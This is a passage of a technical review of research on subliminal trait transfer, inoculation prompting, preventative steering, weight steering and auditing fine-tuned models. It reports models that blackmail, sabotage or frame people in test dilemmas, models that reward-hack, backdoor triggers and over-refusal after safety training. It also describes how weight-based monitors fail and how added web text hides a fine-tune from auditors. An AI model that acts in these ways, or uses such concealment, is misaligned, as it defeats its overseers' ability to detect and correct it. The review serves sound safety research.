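That team, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, and that the best rank depends on the trait (8 for cats and 64 for eagles). The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same for animal preferences in three models. But "artifact" is too strong a word for the wider phenomenon, because students of steered teachers still learned the vector under full fine-tuning, though less closely, with similarities above 0.3. The strongest early results also came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method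 is not public.

Whether a transferred trait shows up can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt, so an engineer who tested it only under the default would have missed the problem.

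They traced this to particular tokens. In students trained with the default prompt, switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" kept most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. At ranks below 64, the first singular direction of the weight change recovered most of the preference. So although a constant vector can reproduce the trait, the weights seem to store something closer to a rank-one update, with an output direction for the trait and an input pattern that responds to familiar parts of the prompt.

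### Why filtering the text is not enough

The number experiments train on sampled tokens, whereas context distillation normally trains on the teacher's whole next-token distribution, which transfers hidden traits much more effectively. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The teacher was a model with one known vector added at most of its layers. The student had a vector added at the same layers, initialized to zero, and training changed only that vector. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences when trained on full distributions, but fell well short even after tens of thousands when trained on sampled tokens.

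The reason is that some parts of the vector affect the number sequences much more than others. Let Δ be the teacher's vector and F the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small shift in each direction changes the predicted numbers. For small vectors, the first training step points along FΔ instead of Δ. Suppose Δ = (1, 1), and F multiplies the first component by 1 and the second by 0.01. The first step then points along (1, 0.01), with the second component almost missing.

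Further training restores it. After k steps at learning rate η, the student has recovered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of a component that F multiplies by λ. With η = 1, it recovers the first component in one step and about 63% of the second in 100 steps. Sampling noise, however, grows as training recovers the weak components. With N sampled tokens, the noise in a fully recovered component has a standard deviation of about 1/√(Nλ), which is ten times as large for the second component as for the first. Full distributions have no sampling noise, so the student can simply keep training.

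A student with a LoRA can match its teacher in many other ways, so it may recover the vector less precisely. Even so, distilling with full distributions will probably transfer more than the prompt's intended effect, even with only a few hundred examples.

Filtering removes text that a reader or classifier would recognise as expressing a trait. In these experiments, slight changes in the probabilities of ordinary tokens transfer the trait, so a dataset that passes the filter can still transfer it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code and when it paraphrased ordinary instructions. Generating the data with an unrelated model would probably prevent this transfer, but it would also lose the close match between teacher and student that makes context distillation work well.

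### Leaving the intervention on during training

A developer who knows which trait to keep out of the weights can also use prompts and vectors to do that. In context distillation, the student lacks the teacher's prompt, so its weights have to make up the difference. If the student has the prompt too, its weights have less to make up.

Suppose the training data shows an unwanted trait at level 6 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add 6. If a steering vector supplies the 6 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the trait goes away when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 8, training changes the weights to subtract 2, and the model ends up at -2 once the vector is removed. Real models aren't this linear, but the example predicts several of the results below.

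*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, the version that uses a vector. Two other 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the version that uses a prompt.

### Preventative steering

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, replicated preventative steering and compared it with inoculation prompting. Their main case is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on malicious answers to everyday questions. Their vector is the difference in means between evil and non-evil answers. They add twice this vector at layer 20, at every token, during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

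Both methods can also block traits that the developer wants. To measure this effect, the researchers trained on a version of the data written entirely in capital letters and checked how much capitalization the model learned. They then chose strengths at which both methods blocked about half of the capitalization. For inoculation, they did this by drawing each prompt at random from a set of three. A language model scored how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

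| Measure | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after strongly evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capitalization learned (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 | 54.8 |

Stronger settings gave almost complete protection but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. So neither method is as selective as its name suggests, at least when the two traits always appear together.

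The methods differ more when the model is already evil. Grant and colleagues trained the model on the strongly evil data, then continued on the same data with each method. The evil score ended 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than with unprotected training, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation prompts. Raising the steering strength removed more of the trait, as the example with the vector that supplies 8 suggests. A single fixed inoculation prompt did better than the set of three, but in a model with a moderate evil score it removed only 8.7 points on average.

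To see why, the researchers measured whether each training step pushes the activations toward the evil vector or away from it. Training on evil data without protection pushes them toward it. Steering reverses the push, while the prompts bring it close to zero. This explains only part of the protection, because when the researchers removed the component along the evil vector from the gradient, steering still protected the model, though less well, and the prompts worked as before.

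The vector has to represent the right trait. A random vector of the same length reduced the evil score by only 2%, and a sycophancy vector reduced it by 5%. The model is therefore not just associating its bad behaviour with the presence of something unusual.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers had all been rewritten in Spanish and in capitals, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt after training, the model answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead had the reverse effect.

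Tan and colleagues then tested inoculation on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. A similar prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. The prompt does not have to describe a hidden trait exactly. For a dataset with a backdoor, it was enough to say that the assistant was evil when the user's message contained an unusual token, without naming the token. They also report early signs that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

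*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on four flawed datasets. One consisted of programs that cheat by passing only the test shown in the question. During training, the researchers added an instruction to write such programs. When the instruction was removed after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same data without it. The other datasets taught flattery, toxic replies and a false link between high ratings and mentions of ambiance in restaurant reviews.

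Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four comparisons, the correlation between this measure and how well the prompt worked was 0.57 to 0.90. The measure can miss prompts that work. None of their prompts made the base model Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, but the prompts still reduced cheating after training. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

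The downside was small when the data turned out to be clean. Task performance did not fall significantly in any setting, although one model became worse at following instructions.

These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation in production training reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking (gaming the grading) by 75% to 90%. It also warns that an inoculation prompt can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning.

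### Traits that return with the right cue

An inoculated model may learn the trait but express it only in contexts that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when given a system prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers with such a prompt.

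Another of their datasets contains answers that fit Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's answer format. The researchers inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona. Results differed greatly between training runs. A second inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

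Training on the model's own text helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt asking for them. With the prompt restored, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when it was trained on its own wrong answers, and about 22% when it was trained on Qwen's. With harmless variations of the prompt, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited in a similar experiment, but Qwen3-32B did not. Including reasoning in the training data reduced the problem without eliminating it.

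Later work finds the same weakness, but its strength varies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers in 721, in line with the low rate first reported for that model and dataset. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word in the prompts. Every tested prompt that contained the word raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often raised it too.

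Preventative steering leaves no prompt to imitate, but it only partly avoids the problem. Grant and colleagues found that changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil behavior that remained after either method, which means this behavior depended largely on the training context.

### Using a frozen LoRA to hold the trait

Riché and colleagues use a weight change for the same purpose. They first train a LoRA only on examples of the unwanted trait. Then they freeze it and keep it attached to the model while they train a second LoRA on the real data. If W is the original weights and the two LoRAs add ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the model's weights are W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ during the second training run, but the developer deploys only W + ΔW₂.

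This works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. One test aimed to teach a model French from answers written in a cipher it could not use, without teaching it the cipher. Telling the model to use the cipher could not inoculate it, because it could not follow that instruction. The frozen LoRA kept the model from reliably learning the cipher, and the model still learned French. In three tests of this kind, inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods, preventative steering worked well in two, and the frozen LoRA worked well in all three.

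It also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompts did. But over all nine tests, it preserved less of the desired trait than either prompts or steering did, and the confidence intervals were wide. Variants that learn when to apply the frozen LoRA preserved more of the trait but also left more triggers.

### Removing the trait from the teacher

Most of these methods are designed for a fixed dataset that already contains the trait. Someone converting a prompt can also edit the teacher. Suppose the brevity prompt also makes the teacher curt. Let c be the shift the whole prompt causes and u the part that makes the answers curt. Subtracting u from the teacher leaves the student's weights only c − u to learn, the same as adding u to the student during training.

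The two edits therefore teach roughly the same thing. But a student trained with u added is deployed without it, a condition that training never covered. If the teacher is edited instead, the student trains in the same condition in which it will run, which should reduce behaviour that depends on whether u is present. Removing the cat vector from the teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer in the number experiments. *Steering the Teacher* used the same approach to stop students from citing solutions they had never seen.

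Either edit requires the engineer to know the trait and find its direction. If nobody suspects a trait, the only protection is to check the finished model for unexpected changes, both with and without the system prompt used in training.

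## Testing whether the behaviour generalizes the same way after conversion

Two models can behave the same on the data used for a conversion but differently on other inputs, so an approximate conversion needs testing on new inputs. For example, training a safety guideline into Qwen3 made it refuse many harmless requests that it had not refused when the same guideline was given as a prompt.

A thorough test induces the behaviour by prompt, by steering vector and by weight change, using the same inputs for each. The engineer also has to run the unmodified model on those inputs, to subtract any of the behaviour it shows without intervention.

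### Matching strength and data

The three versions should be equally strong on familiar inputs before anyone compares them on new ones. Suppose a brevity prompt shortens answers by 40% on familiar questions and by 20% on a new topic, while a vector shortens them by 60% and 24%. On the new topic, the prompt keeps half of its effect and the vector keeps only two fifths, even though the vector still shortens answers more.

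A prompt has no strength setting, so the engineer measures its average effect first and then adjusts the other versions to match, changing α in h + αv for the vector and k in W + kΔW for the weights. These strengths stay fixed for every other test. Two values of α can give the same trait score, one before the score peaks and one after. The smaller one is the right choice because it damages the text less.

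As an example of matching, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares two weight edits that make Gemma-3-4B refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried one edit at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 and chose 1.5 for the comparison because, at that strength, it refused harmful requests about as often as the other edit in all five categories. This makes it fair to compare how often the two edits refuse harmless requests.

Two versions can have the same average effect but differ on individual prompts. One might shorten every answer by 40%, while the other shortens half of them by 80% and leaves the rest unchanged. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would reveal this. Repeating the conversion with a different random seed also helps, because it shows how much two conversions of the same behaviour differ by chance.

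For a fairer comparison, the vector and the weight change should also come from the same answers, written by the prompted model. A prompt such as "be brief unless the user wants detail" includes an exception, and a vector computed from simple questions won't reflect it because those questions contain no examples of it.

### Which inputs to include

| Inputs | Example for brevity | Why the versions may differ |
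|---|---|---|
| Familiar | New questions of the kind used in the conversion | The averages should agree here, because the engineer matched them |
| New topics | Cooking, after a conversion on history | The vector or weights may rely on features of the old topic |
| New formats | Code, another language, a changed system prompt | A change learned from prose may affect only prose |
| Long conversations | The twentieth reply | The prompt is far back in the text, while a vector can act on every new token |
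| Behaviour not wanted | A request for a long story | The model can weigh a prompt against the request, while a fixed vector pushes regardless |

Evaluators often leave out the last row. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) includes it by testing each vector on two sets of prompts. For a refusal vector, one set contains harmful requests, where refusals should rise, and the other contains harmless prompts, where a high score means the vector causes needless refusals.

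Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test steering methods in *FaithSteer-BENCH* for control of the target behaviour, damage to general ability, and robustness to prompt changes. For each method, they use separate calibration data to choose the strength that gives the most control, and never readjust it. The strengths are therefore not matched between methods.

On a hallucination task with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a difference-in-means vector raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered model scored 0.67 when the prompt described a different role. Measuring how much of the vector's effect was lost also requires the unsteered model's score with the new role, because the role itself may affect the answers. All the tasks are multiple choice, so the benchmark doesn't test long conversations or open-ended writing.

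### Fifty behaviours by prompt and by vector

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, paired each prompt with 20 questions, and took the difference in mean activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

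| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires. The evidence is consistent for public figures, which did worst at every stage of the study, but weaker for archetypes. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores of any category, and personality traits peaked lower. The table shows the opposite order, so the low average for archetypes may come from the strengths used.

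Steering also damaged the answers far more than prompting did. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against about 80 with prompting, and their coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. Perin and colleagues accepted only edits that scored at least 70 for coherence. A steered model that scores 90 for extraversion but gives irrelevant answers is a poor replacement for a prompted one. A comparison at matched coherence might have ranked the two methods differently. The study describes fine-tuning as a third method but reports scores only for steering and prompting, so it provides no evidence about weight changes.

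Bas and Novak tried to predict from the vector itself which behaviours would convert well, using the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples. Across the 50 behaviours, this distance had a correlation of −0.05 with the trait score, which is no better than chance.

Part of the difference between prompts and vectors comes from how they act on individual tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of activation steering and finds that common steering methods don't reproduce its effects. The paper's own method steers along a single direction but varies the strength from token to token. It outperformed the usual vectors and compared well with prompting on personas and on AxBench, a benchmark of steering toward given concepts. Prompting was still better on IF-Eval, where the instructions are too complex for one direction.

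*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also found that prompting worked best on AxBench, even though the paper's improved constant vector beat the best other activation method by 48% to 70%. Converting a detailed instruction into one vector will therefore probably lose some of the instruction's effect, even on familiar inputs.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

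Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, built a vector of weight changes and an activation vector from the same kind of data, and compared how well they generalized. They gave a model a system prompt asking for a trait and recorded its answers to simple questions. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those answers without the prompt, which gave the weights θ₊. A second copy, θ₋, learned from answers written under a prompt asking for the opposite trait. The contrastive weight vector is

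w = θ₊ − θ₋

and the steered model has the weights θ₀ + kw, where θ₀ is the original model and k sets the strength. A negative k steers away from the trait.

Subtracting the second fine-tune removes what both copies learned, such as the length and format of the answers. If c is the shared change and t the change due to the trait, and if changes to the weights simply add, then

θ₊ = θ₀ + c + t and θ₋ = θ₀ + c − t

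so w = 2t. An ordinary task vector, θ₊ − θ₀, would equal c + t and carry the shared change along. The contrastive vector is the weight-space counterpart of a difference in means.

Fierro and Roger used narrow training data because developers may be able to judge an AI's behaviour only in situations much simpler than those in which they deploy it. They tested on inputs that differed from this data in several ways.

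The sycophancy evaluation used questions further from the training data than those in earlier steering studies. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answers and not only their tone.

They also trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user suggested an answer that was always right. In the test problems the user was always wrong, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again counteracted the sycophancy better than activation steering did.

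In another test, a model steered with "evil" vectors answered multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. Weight steering carried over to direct answers better than activation steering did. When the model reasoned before answering, results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often produced reasoning that disagreed with the final answer.

The last experiment tested whether examples of egregiously harmful questions alone could restore refusals in a model trained never to refuse questions from the mathematics test GSM8K. The test set, GSMDanger, contains harmful questions phrased like GSM8K problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the training run may not need a contrastive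 vector.

Both vectors came from the same data, so a difference in the examples can't explain these results. But besides being applied in different places, the vectors differ in two other ways. The weight vector's effect varies from token to token, and it was produced by training, whereas the activation vector is an average. Meral and colleagues found that trained activation vectors can do far better than averaged ones, so testing an activation vector trained on the same answers would help separate the effect of training from the other differences. Strengths for weights and activations also aren't on the same scale, so the weakness of activation steering on new questions is informative only to the extent that the two methods had similar effects on familiar ones. The finding about tone and content is harder to attribute to strength alone.

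### Larger side effects in a later test

Fierro and Roger measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. Perin and colleagues later tested contrastive weight steering on GSM8K, where the model has to work out an answer. Weight steering produced higher trait scores than the ordinary steering vector in all six combinations of model and trait, but some of the edits made the models much worse at mathematics.

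| Model and trait added | Trait score, weight steering | GSM8K, unedited (%) | GSM8K, steering vector (%) | GSM8K, weight steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 90.7 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 99.1 | 77.1 | 73.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama, sycophantic | 87.1 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen, evil | 65.6 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 100.0 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
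| Qwen, sycophantic | 91.0 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 63.8 |

Subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama did even more harm. The model's trait score on prompts that asked it to hallucinate fell from 97.5 to 3.3, as intended, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by only 4 points, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop on GSM8K.

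These results don't show that weight steering is inherently more harmful, because Perin and colleagues chose each method's setting for its trait score and the strengths don't match. A smaller k might have preserved mathematical ability. The closest thing in the table to a matched comparison is Qwen's sycophancy, where the two methods reached nearly equal trait scores, 91.0 and 90.5, and weight steering lowered the GSM8K score by about 12 points more. The trait questions also resemble those used to find the vectors, so the experiment confirms that contrastive weight vectors are strong but doesn't test the claim that they generalize further.

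### Flagging misaligned fine-tunes by their weights

A contrastive weight vector can also help to detect a trait. Let τ be the weights after some fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Fierro and Roger computed the cosine similarity

cos(τ, w) = τᵀw / (‖τ‖‖w‖)

with w a vector for "evil". They obtained w either from personality questions or from other fine-tunes that had caused emergent misalignment. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment from fine-tunes on control data. LoRA fine-tunes gave clearer results than full fine-tuning.

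This method doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves, which is useful when the bad behaviour is rare or needs a trigger. But its output is a single number, and Fierro and Roger doubt that anyone could act on that alone. They also point out that w may represent only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise. The method would also miss a model whose weights look ordinary but which reasons its way to a harmful plan while running.

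The choice of direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the direction in which a tiny weight change most quickly raises a measure of misalignment. Three models misaligned by fine-tuning had cosine similarities of 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this direction. The first training step on insecure code had a similarity five to seven times as high, and the first step on harmless chat had a higher one still. A monitor based on this direction would therefore flag training on harmless chat before the misaligned models.

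That direction describes only the area close to the original weights, and a full training run moves well outside it. Fierro and Roger's vector connects two finished fine-tunes, so it avoids this problem. But the result shows why a monitor needs harmless fine-tunes for comparison. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, so a similarity can be a hundred times the chance level and still not indicate misalignment.

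### Does a vector reproduce emergent misalignment?

The vectors that Cao and colleagues extracted from models fine-tuned on insecure code made the original models comply with harmful requests. This alone does not show how closely their behaviour matches that of the fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of requests on two benchmarks that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
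|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. This conclusion depends on the steering strength, which they set to three times the vector's measured length for every model. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the steered model's misalignment rate was 0.3% at the measured length, 37.4% at 2.5 times that length, 12.8% at 3 times and zero at 5 times, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. The fine-tuned model's rate was 19.8%, so steering caused more misalignment than fine-tuning at 2.5 times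 the measured length and less at the other three strengths. A matched test would use the strength between 1 and 2.5 times the measured length at which the steered model also reaches about 20%, then check whether the two models fail on the same requests.

The existing results suggest that behaviour often doesn't generalize the same way after conversion. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models were no more compliant than the originals, but steering with vectors taken from the fine-tuned models did increase compliance. The steered models also answered some requests that the fine-tuned ones refused. The fine-tuned models were more prone to putting unnecessary code in their answers. On a 0–100 scale for such code, the harmful answers of the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.3, compared with 11.4 for the steered model. The vectors seem to reproduce the loss of refusals but leave out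 much of the coding habit.

The effect is specific to harmful training data. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports raised the rate of harmful answers, while vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code didn't produce a comparable increase.

StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI measure only part of emergent misalignment. They consist of direct requests for harm, so Cao and colleagues mainly measured how far refusals broke down. The original experiments used open-ended questions about subjects such as power and social views, and their misaligned models could still refuse direct requests for harm. To test whether a vector reproduces emergent misalignment itself, an auditor should also ask those open-ended questions.

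### Training on reasons and training on cases like the test

A behaviour can also fail to generalize because the training data taught too little, whatever form the change takes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers fine-tuned it on different datasets:

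| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 | 3 |
| The same kind of data, enlarged | about 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

To produce the data with ethical reasoning, the developers gave the model a system prompt with instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They then removed the prompt and trained on the answers, which is a form of context distillation on sampled text. The scenarios were the same kind in both cases, so the drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the reasoning helped. But the test dilemmas in that comparison were much like the training ones.

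The advice data is a harder test of generalization, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit for misaligned behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had not improved the audit results. Production models also show that training on such dilemmas generalizes poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

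Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the differences. The datasets still differed in other ways, including that Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. The advantage of the advice data may therefore owe as much to the quality of the answers as to the change of setting. Rewriting the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way would help settle this.

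They also found that, in variants of a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An engineer who has trained a behaviour into the weights can easily test it in a new format by changing the assistant's name in the system prompt and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

Training on documents has given mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a failure with a related approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent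 tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI's model and documents differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but developers can't assume that either result will carry over to another model.

In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

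## Using activation and weight differences to audit fine-tuned models

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs a tester thinks of. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often doesn't know what the training changed, let alone which question would reveal it. If the base model is also available, the auditor can compare the two models directly, which researchers call model diffing. The available methods need different kinds of access:

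| What the auditor does | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model | Replies | Not needed | – |
| Compares outputs | Scores for every possible next token | The same | Ordinary text |
| Compares activations | Weights, to run the model and record activations | The same | Ordinary text |
| Compares weights | Weights | Weights | – |
| Attaches an adapter that describes the change | Weights | Weights, to train the adapter | Many fine-tuned models with known behaviours |

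None of these methods requires the training data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such data is often unpublished or too large to work with. It can also look harmless, like the number sequences that trained a model to favor cats.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model trained on a narrow subject carries traces of it even when reading about something else. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) makes those traces readable in four steps:

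1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general corpus. At the middle layer, average the activation differences over the texts, separately for each position. This gives five vectors.
2. Translate each vector into words. One tool, the logit lens, applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final activation into next-token scores. Another, Patchscope, inserts the scaled vector into a prompt where each word is followed by a copy of itself, then records which word the model predicts next.
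3. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 ordinary requests, using the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.
4. Give the words and answers to an investigating agent (GPT-5), which proposes what the training was about. The agent may also send a limited number of prompts to both models.

For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When it was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model's response included the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

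Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual property, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong baking instructions, from invented documents that presented them as true. Six had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one expressed a love of cats. Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, and higher grades required details.

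| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues describe this as more than twice the success at finding the broad objective and over 30 times the success at finding details. The second ratio divides 30% by 1%, so a few lucky guesses by the chat-only agent would have changed it greatly, and the gain on broad objectives is more reliable.

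The auditor may not need the exact parent model. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers used the earlier version from before chat training for the comparison, instead of the chat model. The agent's grades did not change significantly, even though the comparison now also included the changes from chat training.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's predictions by undoing what training had changed along each one, as in the necessity test described earlier. This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning had overfitted them. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its loss by always favoring that subject. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but undoing the changes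 along control directions had about the same effect.

The controls were differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens. These are stricter controls than random vectors because the model is likely to use such directions. But the experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, so it shows that the vectors help a model fit its training documents but not that they cause it to believe the false facts.

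### How ordinary data hides the trace

If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it, and it does. Minder and colleagues added different amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, the agent's average grade was at most 2 in every setting. With 80,000, steering with the vectors barely moved the answers closer to the training documents.

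Llama also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to detect. This effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, where the added text mainly hid the training. Anyone who wants to conceal a fine-tune can easily add such text, and a developer may add it without meaning to conceal anything.

Broad training leaves little trace. The researchers found few or no readable traces of ordinary chat tuning, and only partial traces in vision-language models adapted to a particular field. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tunes made for research. An auditor can use a clear trace to decide what to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

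### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. For a context x and a possible next token v, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(fine-tuned; x) − ℓᵛ(base; x)

where ℓ is the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. A token can rank highly even if it remains too unlikely to appear in the model's replies.

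A variant groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. When applied to a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, it produced one group of tokens about baking and another about programming. A third group consisted of fragments of capitalised words from headings in the training documents.

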